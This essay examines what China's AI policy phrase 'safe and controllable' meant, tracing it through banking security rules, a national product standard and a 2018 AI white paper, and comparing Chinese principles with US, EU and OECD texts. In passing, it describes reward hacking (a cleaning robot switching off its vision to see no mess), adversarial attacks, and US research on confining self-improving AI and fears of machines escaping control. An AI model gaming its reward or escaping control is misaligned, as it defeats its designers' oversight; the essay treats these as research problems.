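Xinhua reported on 26 May that the Beijing principles had been released on 25 May, and China Daily (2019) repeated that date on 28 May. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), a commentary from mid-June, and New America both give 28 May as the release date. Both may have used the date of a later report or web page.

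The committee started work in February 2019 according to Liu, or in March according to New America, and it is unclear which is right. Both dates are before the release of the Beijing principles, and in May the science minister, Wang Zhigang, said that the committee was drafting principles. It therefore had between two and a half and four and a half months to write its text, and some of that time overlapped with work on the Beijing principles.

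It also took suggestions from outside, including through the online call. New America mentions that Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist, reportedly sent written recommendations for the first meeting. Their content is not known, so it is impossible to judge whether they influenced the wording.

ChinAI's newsletter report *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) says that two local government bodies, Beijing's science and technology commission and the Haidian District government, set up the Beijing Academy in November 2018 with support from the science ministry. That support lends some plausibility to TechNode's guess that the ministry "very likely" approved the principles, though TechNode offers no evidence for it.

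Zeng Yi is the only person known to have worked on both sets of principles. Xinhua called him the academy's director, but the Berggruen Institute's profile, *Yi Zeng*, gives him a narrower post, as head of the academy's research centre on AI ethics and governance. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Yi Zeng*, he also leads work on a brain-inspired design intended as a step towards AGI. Zeng was the lead drafter of the clause on AGI, and because he was trying to build AGI himself, he is unlikely to have used the term loosely.

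The two groups had other connections. Huang Tiejun of Peking University sat on the committee, and ChinAI names him as the academy's dean later in 2019, though this doesn't show that he helped write the Beijing principles. The committee's company members came from JD.com and Megvii, the two firms that had set up joint laboratories with the academy by its autumn conference. Xue's university, Tsinghua, endorsed the Beijing text. Only Li Renhan and Gao Qiqi, a scholar at the East China University of Political Science and Law, had no visible link of this kind.

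Five of the committee's seven members were connected to the academy or its partners, so the similar wording of the two texts is not evidence that two independent groups reached the same view. The difference in their clauses on future AI is more informative. The Beijing text's lead drafter was on the committee, and the text had been public for three weeks when the committee published its own principles. The committee therefore knew that the Beijing text used the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence", but still used only "more advanced AI" in its own. Accounts of the drafting don't show whether anybody objected to the two terms or whether the members preferred a broader one.

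## The first reading: state security and technological self-reliance

In the first reading, "safe and controllable" refers to state control over technology and China's independence from foreign suppliers. The main argument for this reading is the phrase's history. Many officials who read it in the 2017 plan had probably seen it before, in rules about which computers a bank could buy. It had been in use for at least five years by 2013, according to The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017), and English writers on computing policy usually translate it as "secure and controllable".

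### Foreign technology as a security risk

The Chinese government had long tried to keep foreign products out of sensitive systems. According to Laskai and Segal's *The Encryption Debate in China* (2019), a 1999 directive effectively banned foreign encryption products. Foreign companies and governments protested, and by March 2000 officials had narrowed the directive to products whose core function was encryption. In 2007 the government began to rank information systems from one to five by their importance to national security and social order. According to *Preventing Deglobalization* (2016), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, systems at level three or above, including those of banks, could use only security products that came from Chinese-owned companies and had Chinese intellectual property at their core.

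In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, leaked documents about US surveillance. Laskai and Segal write that the leaks confirmed what many in China already believed, that American equipment left Chinese networks open to eavesdropping. The leaks also strengthened efforts to promote "secure and controllable" technology. A committee of the US House of Representatives had warned in 2012 that China might spy through network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and Chinese commentators applied the same reasoning to Cisco, Microsoft and six other American companies.

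In a 2016 speech that The China Project quotes, Xi said China was still "under others' control in core technologies of key fields". The usual Chinese wording of this complaint, 受制于人, means to be at others' mercy and has no character in common with *kekong*, though the quoted English sounds like the exact opposite of "controllable".

### The banking rules of 2014

On 3 September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission and three other departments issued opinions on the use of "secure and controllable" technology in banks. On 26 December the commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which later wrote the AI action plan, followed with a guide to carrying them out. As the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quotes the guide, technology qualified if it could meet banks' information security needs and if its "technical risks, outsourcing risks, and supply chain risks are controllable".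 Chen, Han and Zhang, of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, explained the three risks:

- Technical risk includes the danger that a bank can no longer identify, monitor and control the risks in the technology it uses.
- Outsourcing risk means that a bank loses technical skills, suffers interruptions or leaks information because outsiders do the work.
- Supply-chain risk means that repairs, support or upgrades stop, because of an interrupted supply or restrictions on intellectual property, and the system may collapse.

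This definition does not exclude foreign products. Control belongs to the bank, which must be able to understand its systems and keep them running.

The annex was much more demanding. The regulators sorted technology into ten categories and more than 60 sub-categories, from operating systems and routers to cash machines and consulting, and set conditions for each. King & Wood Mallesons' *China Banking IT regulation tightened up* (2015) lists four notable ones, not all of which applied to every product:

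- The supplier had to set up research and service centres in China.
- Chinese citizens or institutions had to own or control the intellectual property.
- The supplier had to file its source code, the human-readable text of a program, with the banking regulator.
- The risks in the supply chain had to be controllable, which the firm thought might amount to more localisation.

Banks had to increase their share of such technology by at least 15 percent each year and reach 75 percent by 2019. They also had to set aside at least 5 percent of a budget for research. Chen and colleagues describe the aim as "independent control of the core knowledge".

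The U.S. Chamber reports that officials at the commission said informally that they took the phrase to mean products made in China, with the source code stored and the research done there. The Chamber opposed the rules, so its account of private remarks calls for some caution. But King & Wood Mallesons, which was advising banks on how to comply, also saw a preference for domestic suppliers, "though not in an express manner".

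Chen and colleagues argued that independent control did not require localisation. They said a foreign company could also be controllable if it shared its intellectual property and formed joint ventures in China, or opened a technical centre to serve Chinese banks. They added that the guide hadn't set criteria for "independent control". Even on this more generous view, the conditions were mostly about a supplier's hold over a bank and had little to do with whether the software calculated interest correctly.

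### Suspension, and the phrase without the conditions

The rules lasted only a few months. Foreign business groups protested to the Communist Party's leading group on cyberspace, and in March 2015 the US government questioned the rules at the World Trade Organization. The next month the US commerce secretary met Premier Li Keqiang, and Beijing soon announced a suspension. In June it promised to withdraw the guidelines and invite public comment on a new draft. (CSIS's *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China*, from a Washington think tank, dates the banking regulation to 2013, but the opinions and the guide are both from 2014.)

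CSIS found that banks kept asking suppliers whether their products were "secure and controllable", and that Chinese companies used the phrase in their marketing, although it had no official definition. In October 2015 the insurance regulator published a draft rule with the same requirement. According to the U.S. Chamber, the regulator removed all references to domestically owned intellectual property, local research and domestically developed encryption from its revised draft of April 2016. It kept "secure and controllable", along with demands for domestic certification and for storing data in China. Regulators could therefore use the phrase without requiring Chinese ownership.

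Some officials still openly linked "secure and controllable" technology with local products. In January 2016 Wang Yonghong, who headed the science and technology department of China's central bank, published an article on the subject. According to *PBoC Official Advocates for Resuming "Secure & Controllable" Requirements in Financial Sector*, a summary by the American industry body USITO, Wang made this link explicitly and alleged that American products were full of backdoors, or hidden ways into a system. He also proposed that banks should, for a time, be more tolerant of lower quality and security defects in Chinese products.

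If the summary is accurate, Wang's proposal is the most direct evidence for the self-reliance reading in the history of the phrase. An engineer would not normally call a product more secure while expecting it to have more security defects. Wang's reasoning makes sense only if the main danger comes from the supplier.

### What Xi asked for in 2016

In July 2016 the party leadership and the State Council published an outline for the spread of information technology. In the U.S. Chamber's translation, one sentence sets the goals of ending China's reliance on others for core technology by 2025 and forming a "secure and controllable information technology industry system".

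Xi returned to the subject at a Politburo study session on 9 October. Dawn's *Xi says China must speed up plans for domestic network technology* (2016) reported that he wanted domestic alternatives to replace insecure internet technology sooner. In the official Chinese summary, he called for a faster programme of replacement with 国产自主可控 ("domestic and autonomously controllable") products and for a 安全可控 information technology system. The wording suggests that domestic replacement was a means to a safe and controllable system.

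But Xi also used the phrase for foreign technology. Zhejiang Online (2016), in a commentary on the session, repeated his instruction to work out four things:

- what China can import, provided that it is safe and controllable
- what it can import, absorb and improve
- what it can develop together with others
- what it must create through its own efforts.

Here 安全可控 is a condition on imports, and independent innovation comes under a separate heading, so the phrase can't simply have meant "made in China". The commentator added that the four headings apply to different stages of work on a core technology, so China might import one part of a system and have to develop another itself.

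After that, Xi put more emphasis on developing technology at home. New America's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* (2018) recounts that he called for "self-reliance" in April 2018, while the United States and other countries were considering limits on technology ties with China.

### From draft standards to a national standard

Foreign companies had complained that nobody had defined the phrase, and officials responded with technical standards. In late 2016 TC260, a national committee on information security standards, had draft standards for processors, operating systems and office software. The European Chamber, which represents European companies, asked the committee in its *Submission of Comments to TC260 on Secure & Controllable Standards* (2016) to remove the demands for source code and for keeping data in China. It also asked whether these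 "recommended" standards would become compulsory in practice for state companies.

CSIS describes a scoring system with no official pass mark, so customers could decide what score to demand. Under "product design reproductivity", a supplier had to reproduce the full process of designing its product and explain the critical technology. Under "product sustainability", evaluators judged whether the core team and the products were free from the influence of "economic and political factors". An American company subject to its own government's export controls could easily lose points on that second criterion. Industry sources told CSIS that the committee had deleted the source-code demand from the final versions. CSIS still described "safe and controllable" and its variant "indigenous and controllable" as "code words to favor local Chinese companies".

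The drafts became a five-part national standard, GB/T 36630, issued on 17 September 2018 and in force from 1 April 2019. The "T" marks it as recommended. A commercial translation of the first part, the Standardization Administration of the People's Republic of China's *Controllability Evaluation Index for Security of Information Technology Products* (2018), uses the awkward phrase "controllability for security". The Chinese titles in a standards library entry, NDLS's *Controllability evaluation index for security of information technology products* (2018), show that this phrase translates the familiar 安全可控.

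In this standard, the user has control and the supplier is the likely threat. The Standardization Administration says that the purpose of 安全可控 is to protect three rights of the user:

- **Control of data.** The supplier must not obtain the user's data without authorisation.
- **Control of the product.** The supplier must not operate the user's product over the network without authorisation.
- **Choice of product.** The supplier must not exploit the user's dependence, for example by withholding reasonable technical support, forcing the user to update or maliciously interrupting supply.

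This is closer to an official explanation of the phrase than anything in the six AI documents. In the city with the AI traffic lights, it would cover a foreign supplier that stopped sending updates or secretly changed the signals, but not the flooded underpass, where the model fails without any interference from the supplier. The standard does require products to match their claimed functions, which is partly a matter of reliability, but it does so to protect the user's data and control.

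The standard doesn't openly discriminate against foreign companies. A Chinese supplier could violate all three rights, and the administration asks for objective evaluation with uniform scoring. National security appears at the end of its list of risks, in a catch-all for other situations that may endanger "national security and the public interest". China's internet regulator had used a similar catch-all in its February 2017 draft rules on security reviews, where "security and controllability" were the basic criteria.

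The timing supports the first reading. The administration issued the standard about six weeks before the Politburo's session on AI, and it took effect eleven weeks before the national principles came out. An AI system would also fit the standard's broad definition of an information technology product, which covers hardware, software, systems and services that handle data. But the four detailed parts cover only processors, operating systems, office software and general-purpose computers.

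### The AI Security White Paper of 2018

By then the phrase was also common in discussions of AI. In May 2018 Robin Li, the head of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said that "security and controllability" was the highest principle for AI research and development. CSIS treats this as promotion, similar to the claims of companies that sold to banks. That may be right, but the remark doesn't show whether Li meant that Baidu's AI was Chinese or that it was safe to use.

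The AI Security White Paper contains much more evidence. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research academy under the industry ministry, wrote it, and New America published translated excerpts in February 2019. The paper divides AI security (*anquan*) into risks, applications and management, and sorts the risks into six classes.

| Class of risk | What the academy includes | Example in the traffic system |
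|---|---|---|
| Network | Vulnerabilities and backdoors in networks and in the software used to build models; attacks that use AI | An intruder gets in through a flaw in the software |
| Data | Biased training data, tampering, leaks of private data | The designers use data only from ordinary days |
| Algorithm | Faulty design and decisions, "black-box" algorithms, defective models | Nobody can explain why the model sent cars into the underpass |
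| Information | AI used to spread information; the content of smart products | The app publishes closures around a protest |
| Society | Structural unemployment, harm to ethics, possible injury | Control-room staff lose their jobs |
| State | Threats to military security and the political system | Opponents of the government use the system's data to organise |

A foreign supplier that stops sending updates doesn't fit neatly into any of the six classes. The academy instead covers dependence on foreigners under management, where one of its six tasks is a "controllable ecology". This means more research where the AI industry has bottlenecks, to guarantee "the secure and controllable development of AI". "Controllable" here applies to the network of companies and technologies that AI depends on.

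The academy's recommendations are more specific. It compares China's AI industry to an inverted triangle, heavy on applications and light on foundations. To correct this, it wants major research projects aimed at the "secure and controllable development" of sensors, smart chips and basic algorithms. It also wants a "secure and controllable" roadmap for key AI technologies to solve the "stranglehold" problem, the risk that foreign suppliers could cut off parts China can't make. The academy thus applies the phrase to AI with the same meaning it had in the banking rules.

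The applications support the state-security part of the first reading. They include "information censorship", in which AI helps people review large amounts of harmful online content quickly, and "public opinion monitoring", which the academy says will improve social governance and ensure national security. A system that censors well therefore contributes to AI security as the academy defines it. The content-control standards of 2025 made the same link. The academy also treats accidents partly as a problem of public opinion. It accepts that immature driverless cars and robots may cause incidents, and recommends that propaganda about them reduce "social anxiety".

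### How far the meaning carries over

The white paper also contains the best evidence that the first reading is not the whole explanation, because it covers topics that a paper concerned only with foreign suppliers and public order would not need to. The academy attributes AI's risks partly to immature technology, including algorithms that nobody can explain and a heavy dependence on data. It later adds poor robustness and weak adaptation to uncertain environments, and proposes to work on these problems with researchers abroad. The academy also wants safety supervision pilots for driverless cars and service robots. The paper's introduction traces concern about AI from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to the Asilomar Principles, 23 principles for beneficial AI published in 2017 with the support of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

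The white paper also applies the word "controllable" to two different things. In the passages on chips and bottlenecks, it refers to the technology China depends on. In the chapter on supervision, the academy wants the effects of new technology on industry and society to stay "within the controllable range", much as in the 2017 plan's measure on supervision. Because one institute used the word in both ways in a single document, the word's use in the banking rules can't establish what it meant in the 2017 plan.

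"Safe and controllable" may have taken on a new meaning when the national principles of 2019 applied it to AI. Suppose the city buys its traffic model from an American company that explains every decision, has tested the model in floods and gives staff a manual override. The system could do well on nearly all ten properties in the fifth principle but might fail the banking annex's requirements on intellectual property. A Chinese-owned model that nobody can explain could have the opposite result. Even when the documents share a term, they apply it to different things. In the product standard, traceability applies to the supply chain, whereas the expert committee lists it as a property of AI systems.

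Chinese also has a more precise term for self-reliance, 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), "autonomously controllable". *Zizhu* means acting on one's own authority, and in technology policy it usually refers to the country or its companies. The State Council could have used this term if it had wanted to say only that China should not depend on foreign suppliers. This is some evidence that "safe and controllable" meant more than self-reliance, but CSIS found that officials used both terms to favour local companies, and Xi put them side by side in 2016. The drafters may also have avoided 自主可控 because the 2017 plan uses 自主 for machines that operate on their own, so a reader might have taken the term to mean AI that was both autonomous and controllable.

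This history shows that by 2017 "safe and controllable" had a well-known meaning in computing policy. An official at a bank or the industry ministry would almost certainly have associated it with suppliers, and the white paper shows that experts close to that ministry applied this meaning to AI. But this evidence does not establish what the State Council's drafters intended. The science ministry, which Triolo and Webster saw as a driving force behind the plan, was not one of the two bodies that issued the banking guide. The industry ministry was one of them, but the English version of its own AI action plan does not contain the word "controllable".

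The 2017 plan uses the phrase or a close variant three times, and these uses also do not fit self-reliance well. Two follow passages on problems such as jobs and ethics. The third concerns applications, which the State Council lists separately from its aim for technology. According to the white paper, China was already strong in applications but dangerously dependent on foreign suppliers for chips, sensors and basic algorithms. If the phrase had been mainly a demand for independence from those suppliers, it would have belonged with the aim for technology.

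State security fits the plan better because the measure on supervision also covers national security. It fits Xi's October 2018 remarks even better.

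## The second reading: engineering reliability, compared with Western accident framings

The state security reading explains Xi's remarks of October 2018 fairly well, but it does little to explain the ten properties in the fifth national principle, most of which are engineering properties. On the second reading, "safe and controllable" described machines that work as intended and that people can check and correct. Two sources support this reading. A survey co-written by a member of the committee behind the national principles treats AI safety almost entirely as a technical matter, and the US government used the English words "safe and controllable" in the same sense in 2016.

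### A committee member's account of safety

The committee member was Huang Tiejun, the second of three authors of the survey, which appeared in the journal *Engineering*. Wu, Huang and Gong (2020), in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, introduce the 2017 plan and both sets of 2019 principles and then turn to the techniques that could put such principles into practice. They divide these techniques into four groups:

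- testing, which compares what goes into a model with what comes out
- verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a model keeps to a rule
- interpretation, which helps people understand how a model reached its result
- provenance, which keeps a record of the data, models and steps behind a decision.

These four groups cover at least seven of the ten properties. Interpretation bears on transparency and explainability; testing and verification bear on reliability, robustness and resistance to interference; and provenance bears on auditability and traceability. Someone turning the fifth principle into a laboratory's work programme could start with these groups.

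Controllability, however, has no technique of its own. The nearest candidates are monitoring running systems and "runtime sandboxing", which confines a program so that it can't affect anything outside. Wu and colleagues use the word "controllable" only once in their running text, in a list of the four principles that the internet company Tencent announced in 2018. They summarise the 2017 plan as demanding "trustable and reliable" AI. The survey therefore gives much stronger support for reading "safe" as an engineering idea than for reading "controllable" that way.

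It does describe how engineers should correct a system. They define the task, prepare the data, train the model and test it. If the model fails, they redesign it, recheck the data and train it again. After release they keep examining its behaviour, and they start again if they find a violation. After the flood in the city with the AI traffic lights, the company would add wet days to the training data and release a better model some weeks later. This is slower than the prompt human takeover in the industry pledge, and it wouldn't have helped the drivers in the underpass.

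Government also has a different role here than in the banking rules. Wu and colleagues expect government auditors to use provenance records when they investigate an accident or a legal case. They don't discuss dependence on foreign suppliers or threats to the political system.

### Attacks, proofs and unsolved problems

The survey's part on "safety and robustness" deals almost entirely with adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the model give a wrong answer. In the survey's example, a hacker alters an image of a street crossing so that the model overlooks the pedestrians. The result would be a fatal accident caused by an attack. The US research plan of 2016 puts the same kind of attack under "Securing against attacks". Wu and colleagues were writing in English and could have called it "security", but they called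 it "safety", much as a Chinese author would use *anquan* for both.

Testers make adversarial examples to find a model's weaknesses before an attacker does. They can alter an image, or design a small patch to stick on a lamp post or a hat. A group at Beihang University made such patches look more natural. Researchers at Tsinghua University developed one method that trains models to withstand altered inputs and another that helps detect them. Zhejiang University and the company Alibaba built DEEPSEC, a platform with more than a dozen attack and defence methods.

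Testing can't cover every case. Suppose the city wants a guarantee that the lights at the underpass stay red whenever the water is more than ten centimetres deep. A tester could try a million combinations of sensor readings without a failure, and the next one might still let the cars through. Formal verification aims to prove the rule for every combination. Wu and colleagues explain that this is an NP-complete problem even for simple properties, so in practice the work can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Complete verifiers give exact answers but work only on small networks. Incomplete verifiers put rough geometric bounds around everything a network might do, so they can handle larger networks but may report faults that don't exist.

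According to the paper, no verification method is mature enough for modern deep learning. This makes the soft wording of the fifth principle easier to defend. The committee may have asked AI systems to "gradually achieve" auditability to avoid making a firm demand, but it may also have known that nobody could yet meet one.

Other problems on the survey's unsolved list have less to do with road accidents. Definitions of fairness conflict with one another, few researchers have worked on provenance for AI, and machines lack the common sense to recognise a moral dilemma. The last item on ethical decisions concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Wu and colleagues warn of "reward hacking", where a system exploits loopholes to collect more reward than its designers intended. They blame a "malicious agent", whereas in the Western literature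 that coined most of this vocabulary, reward hacking requires no malice, because the system is doing what its reward encourages.

Huang's article shows that one of the people behind the fifth principle could discuss its subject as ordinary engineering, but not that all seven committee members understood the heading that way. The article is a survey of techniques in an engineering journal, which will naturally make safety look technical, and two of its three authors don't appear among the committee's members. Li Renhan, another member, had connected control with regulators.

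### The five accident problems

For their list of accidents, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used a fictional robot that cleans an office.

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean. Its instructions don't mention vases.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
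- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object and has to guess from a few answers.
- Safe exploration: while it experiments with ways of mopping, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: strategies it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

In the first two cases, the designers have written down the wrong objective. In the third, they know what they want, but checking takes too much effort to do often. In the last two, the objective is right, and the problem comes from how the robot learns or the data it learned from.

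Distributional shift, the problem in the flooded underpass example, has the clearest Chinese counterpart. Both sets of 2019 principles cover it with the word "robustness". The industry ministry's action plan and the 2018 white paper also cover it.

"Control Risks" partly covers side effects, since it includes the safety of a system's surroundings. Drafters concerned only with whether the machine worked would not have needed to add that. But they didn't explain why a machine that performs its task well might still damage its surroundings, which is the point of the vase example.

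The resemblance between scalable oversight and the Chinese demands for supervision is mostly in the English words. The expert committee and the industry alliance wanted people to be able to watch a running system. Amodei and colleagues were concerned with an earlier stage, when a system has to learn what people want even though they can judge only a small part of what it does. Close monitoring of the running system would not solve that problem, because the model might already have learned to maximise something easy to measure, such as average speed.

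The six official documents have no counterpart to safe exploration or reward hacking. This comparison is a little unfair, because a cabinet plan or a one-page list of principles can't reasonably be expected to contain a research agenda. The survey in *Engineering* is a better match for the American paper, and it includes reward hacking, though under ethics rather than safety. But American officials included the five problems in a policy document, so the type of document can't fully explain their absence from the Chinese ones.

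The accident framing was a choice by particular researchers. Amodei and colleagues noted that public discussion often used "AI safety" to mean reducing accident risk. They thought talk of superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative, and that it was usually more productive to discuss practical problems with existing methods. They expected these problems to matter more as AI became more capable. Later writers kept the five problems but widened the field. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes them as accidental problems and contrasts them with a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, whose scope includes monitoring and effects on whole systems.

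### "Safe and controllable" in Washington

The White House published two documents on AI in October 2016, nine months before the 2017 plan. One was *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. Its section "Safety and Control" says that developers should not release a system if they lack "justified confidence" that it is "safe and controllable" and releasing it would therefore create an unacceptable risk of serious harm.

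Translators use these words for 安全可控, but the council was not using them to refer to a supplier's nationality. It then described how a system leaves the "closed world" of the laboratory for an "open world" where unpredictable things happen, and it quoted the whole list of cleaning-robot problems. It wanted AI developers to learn from people who build aircraft, power plants and bridges. At one of its workshops, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University had advised developers to write a long list of bad outcomes and design a test for each.

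The Chinese phrase was already several years old in 2016, so the State Council need not have taken it from Washington. The coincidence still shows that people thinking only about engineering could arrive at the same pair of words. The American council also used the words more precisely. It treated "safe and controllable" as a threshold that a system has to pass before release, whereas the Chinese committee wanted systems to keep improving. The American threshold was also weak in practice, because none of the council's safety recommendations made it a rule. The closest one only encouraged AI and safety professionals to keep building a mature field of AI safety engineering.

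The companion document was the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from NITRD, the same council's subcommittee for coordinating research on networking and information technology. The plan's fourth strategy begins with the need for assurance that an AI system will operate "safely and securely, in a controlled manner". NITRD named four sources of difficulty: complex environments, behaviour that emerges as a system learns after release, varying human reactions, and "goal misspecification", where the programmed goal doesn't match the intended one.

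NITRD also wrote that the complex systems people already trust, such as the manual controls of a car, tend to be transparent, credible, auditable, reliable and "recoverable", meaning that the user can take back control when desired. The fifth national principle includes transparency, trustworthiness, auditability, reliability and controllability. This close match is good evidence for the second reading, whether or not any committee member had read the American plan. The main difference is that NITRD specified who takes back control, and the fifth principle does not.

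### A passage on long-term safety

Under the same strategy, NITRD included a short passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It raised the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. To keep such systems safe, it called for research on four subjects:

- systems that monitor themselves for departures from their designers' original goals
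- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods by which a system can infer what its users value and intend
- values that provably survive when a system modifies itself.

This passage appeared more than two and a half years before the Beijing principles. Though only a paragraph long, it is more specific than the two Chinese clauses on future AI, which name no method or line of research. A simple contrast between a far-sighted China and a West preoccupied with household robots is therefore inaccurate.

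The other White House document was more dismissive, though not entirely. In it, the National Science and Technology Council agreed with the private-sector experts who expected no general AI for at least decades. It described the fear that superintelligent machines could escape human control and, at worst, leave humanity extinct, but concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do nearly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: address existing security, privacy and safety risks, and fund research on the longer-term ones. It would be reasonable to describe US policy as accident prevention based on this document alone, but not after reading the NITRD plan.

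### The EU guidelines and the OECD principles

Two Western texts came out within weeks of the Chinese principles. On 8 April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission presented its guidelines after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the group's seven requirements, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". Under this requirement, a person may take part in individual decisions ("human-in-the-loop"), watch over the system ("on-the-loop") or have overall command of it. The requirement also covers people's ability to make informed decisions and their fundamental rights. The second requirement, technical robustness and safety, requires resilient and secure systems with a fallback plan, so that people can prevent or minimize unintentional harm.

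Legal Futures' *Ethical impacts from AI “unimaginable”, says EU think tank* reported that, besides accidents, the experts warned about systems that track and identify people, score them without their knowledge or power lethal autonomous weapons. All of these can work exactly as designed, and the likely user of several is a government. Jaan Tallinn, who has a professional interest in far more capable AI, was also among the 52 experts, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which he co-founded.

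The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its principles on 22 May 2019, three days before the Beijing principles were released. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls for AI systems to be "robust, secure and safe" throughout their lifecycle. They should work appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, in "foreseeable use or misuse" and in other adverse conditions. This makes misuse partly an engineering problem, since developers who foresee that officials might use the traffic cameras to follow former partners would have to account for that in the design.

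Nine days after the OECD text, the Chinese industry alliance used a similar formula in its draft pledge, asking for systems that run safely, reliably and controllably throughout their lifecycle. The OECD text uses two words, "secure" and "safe", where Chinese writers usually use one, 安全. Its formula leaves out control, which appears elsewhere as a "capacity for human determination" among the safeguards for human rights and democratic values. The OECD was no firmer than the Chinese committee, repeatedly limiting its demands to what is appropriate to the context and "consistent with the state of art".

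Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) put the number of signatories at 42, with the United States among them and China not. But at Osaka in June, the leaders of the G20, to which China belongs, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD text. Chinese leaders evidently could accept this vocabulary within days of the national principles. (The OECD revised the recommendation in May 2024, so the 2019 wording is no longer current.)

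The table puts the five Western texts and three of the Chinese ones in order of date.

| Document | Source of harm | Human control | Misuse | State security | Far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | Wrong objectives, costly checking, flawed learning | A side issue, such as letting people shut a system down | Outside the main subject | Outside the main subject | Set aside as too speculative, though the problems should grow |
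| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Unforeseen situations, biased data, too little testing | With safety, a condition for release | Systems need protection against malicious attacks | A separate chapter covers cyber defence and weapons | Decades away; little effect on current policy |
| NITRD, October 2016 | Complex settings, emergent behaviour, wrong goals, human reactions | Users can take back control | Attacks on data, algorithms and sensors | Critical systems must resist attack | Research on systems that improve themselves |
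| 2017 plan, July 2017 | Effects on jobs, law, ethics and privacy; general "safety risks" | Regulation keeps development within a controllable range | Punishment for abuse of data and breaches of privacy | AI may affect it and should also strengthen it | Research on "robot alienation", undefined |
| EU guidelines, April 2019 | Unintended harm, bias, poor handling of data | Oversight protects people's choices and rights | Warnings about tracking, secret scoring and weapons | Not among the seven requirements | Not among the seven requirements |
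| OECD, 22 May 2019 | Unreliable or insecure systems, bias | One safeguard for rights and values | Systems should stay safe under foreseeable misuse | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Beijing principles, 25 May 2019 | Immature or unreliable systems; a "malicious AI race" | A property that developers should improve | Users should know enough to avoid it | Not mentioned | Research on AGI and superintelligence |
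| National principles, 17 June 2019 | Opaque or unreliable systems; risks from AI's development | One of ten properties | Avoid mistaken use; forbid abuse and malicious use | Not mentioned, though "societal security" is a premise | Research on "more advanced AI" |

No column separates all the Chinese texts from all the Western ones. The national principles are closer to the OECD text than to the 2017 plan on state security, and the Beijing principles are similar to the NITRD plan on far more capable AI.

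### What keyword counts miss

Wu and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Zeng Yi and two co-authors collected more than 20 well-known proposals for AI principles and analysed their topics. Zeng later led the drafting of the Beijing principles. The five common topics were security and privacy, safety and reliability, transparency, accountability, and fairness. Human control was not one of them. The study came too early to include the principles of 2019, and Wu and colleagues don't report how many proposals mentioned each topic.

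The first two topics, security and safety, depend on a distinction that Chinese does not usually make. One English version of the fifth national principle has "security assessment" and another has "safety assessment", so the choice of translation would decide which topic a researcher counted. Working from the Chinese does not solve this, because 安全 covers both meanings, and a high count for it in the 2017 plan would not show that the State Council worried about accidents. Even the survey, which lists security and safety separately, puts the hacker at the street crossing under safety.

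Human control presents the opposite problem, because it is easy to miss in a count. The OECD put it under human values, the EU experts gave it its own heading, and the Chinese committee combined it with safety. A researcher who allows one topic per principle would find human control only in the EU guidelines. If the researcher instead counts every mention, a regulator's power over an industry and a driver's control of a car both count as "control". Such counts are reasonable evidence that Chinese and Western drafters discussed the same broad topics, but they can't show what the Chinese drafters wanted to keep safe, or from whom.

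### Where the match ends

The Chinese texts are closest to the accident framing in the remedies they propose. Chinese and Western drafters both wanted robust systems, tests, records that investigators can follow, and people who answer for failures. Chinese and American researchers also worked in the same field. At a machine-learning conference in 2017, a Tsinghua team won both the attack and defence parts of a competition Google organised, and Baidu worked with two American universities on weaknesses in the laser sensors of self-driving cars. When such researchers wrote "robustness" in Chinese, they very probably meant the same thing as their American colleagues.

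The strongest objection to the second reading is that the Chinese texts emphasize control more than accident prevention requires. For Amodei and colleagues, a robot with the right objective and sound training is safe, and the ability to shut it down comes up only in passing. The Chinese committee listed controllability beside reliability, as valuable in its own right. The US National Science and Technology Council also named safety and control together, so the pairing alone does not set the Chinese texts apart. The 2017 plan does differ, because the State Council wanted regulation to keep the whole development of AI within a controllable range. The American council wanted agencies to begin with existing rules for products such as cars and aircraft, and to limit how much any changes to them hindered innovation.

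Some of the Chinese texts also differ from the Western ones over who needs protection. In the 2017 plan and Xi's 2018 remarks, the state is one of the parties that AI might harm. The American documents discuss national security at length, but mostly in terms of defending networks and using weapons lawfully, not as part of what makes a traffic model safe. By 2019 the US government also wanted to protect its own technology. The web page for NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) describes the new American AI Initiative as an effort to "promote and protect" that technology. The EU experts, by contrast, warned about tracking and scoring, which governments themselves might carry out. On this point, the engineering reading is weak for the 2017 plan and Xi's remarks, but much stronger for the two sets of 2019 principles.

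The last difference is that none of the six Chinese documents mentions that a system might correctly pursue a goal its designers got wrong, although NITRD had included this in its short list of difficulties. This omission may help explain the emphasis on control. A manual override appeals to people who have no theory of what will go wrong, because it works whether the cause is a flood, a faulty sensor or a badly chosen goal.

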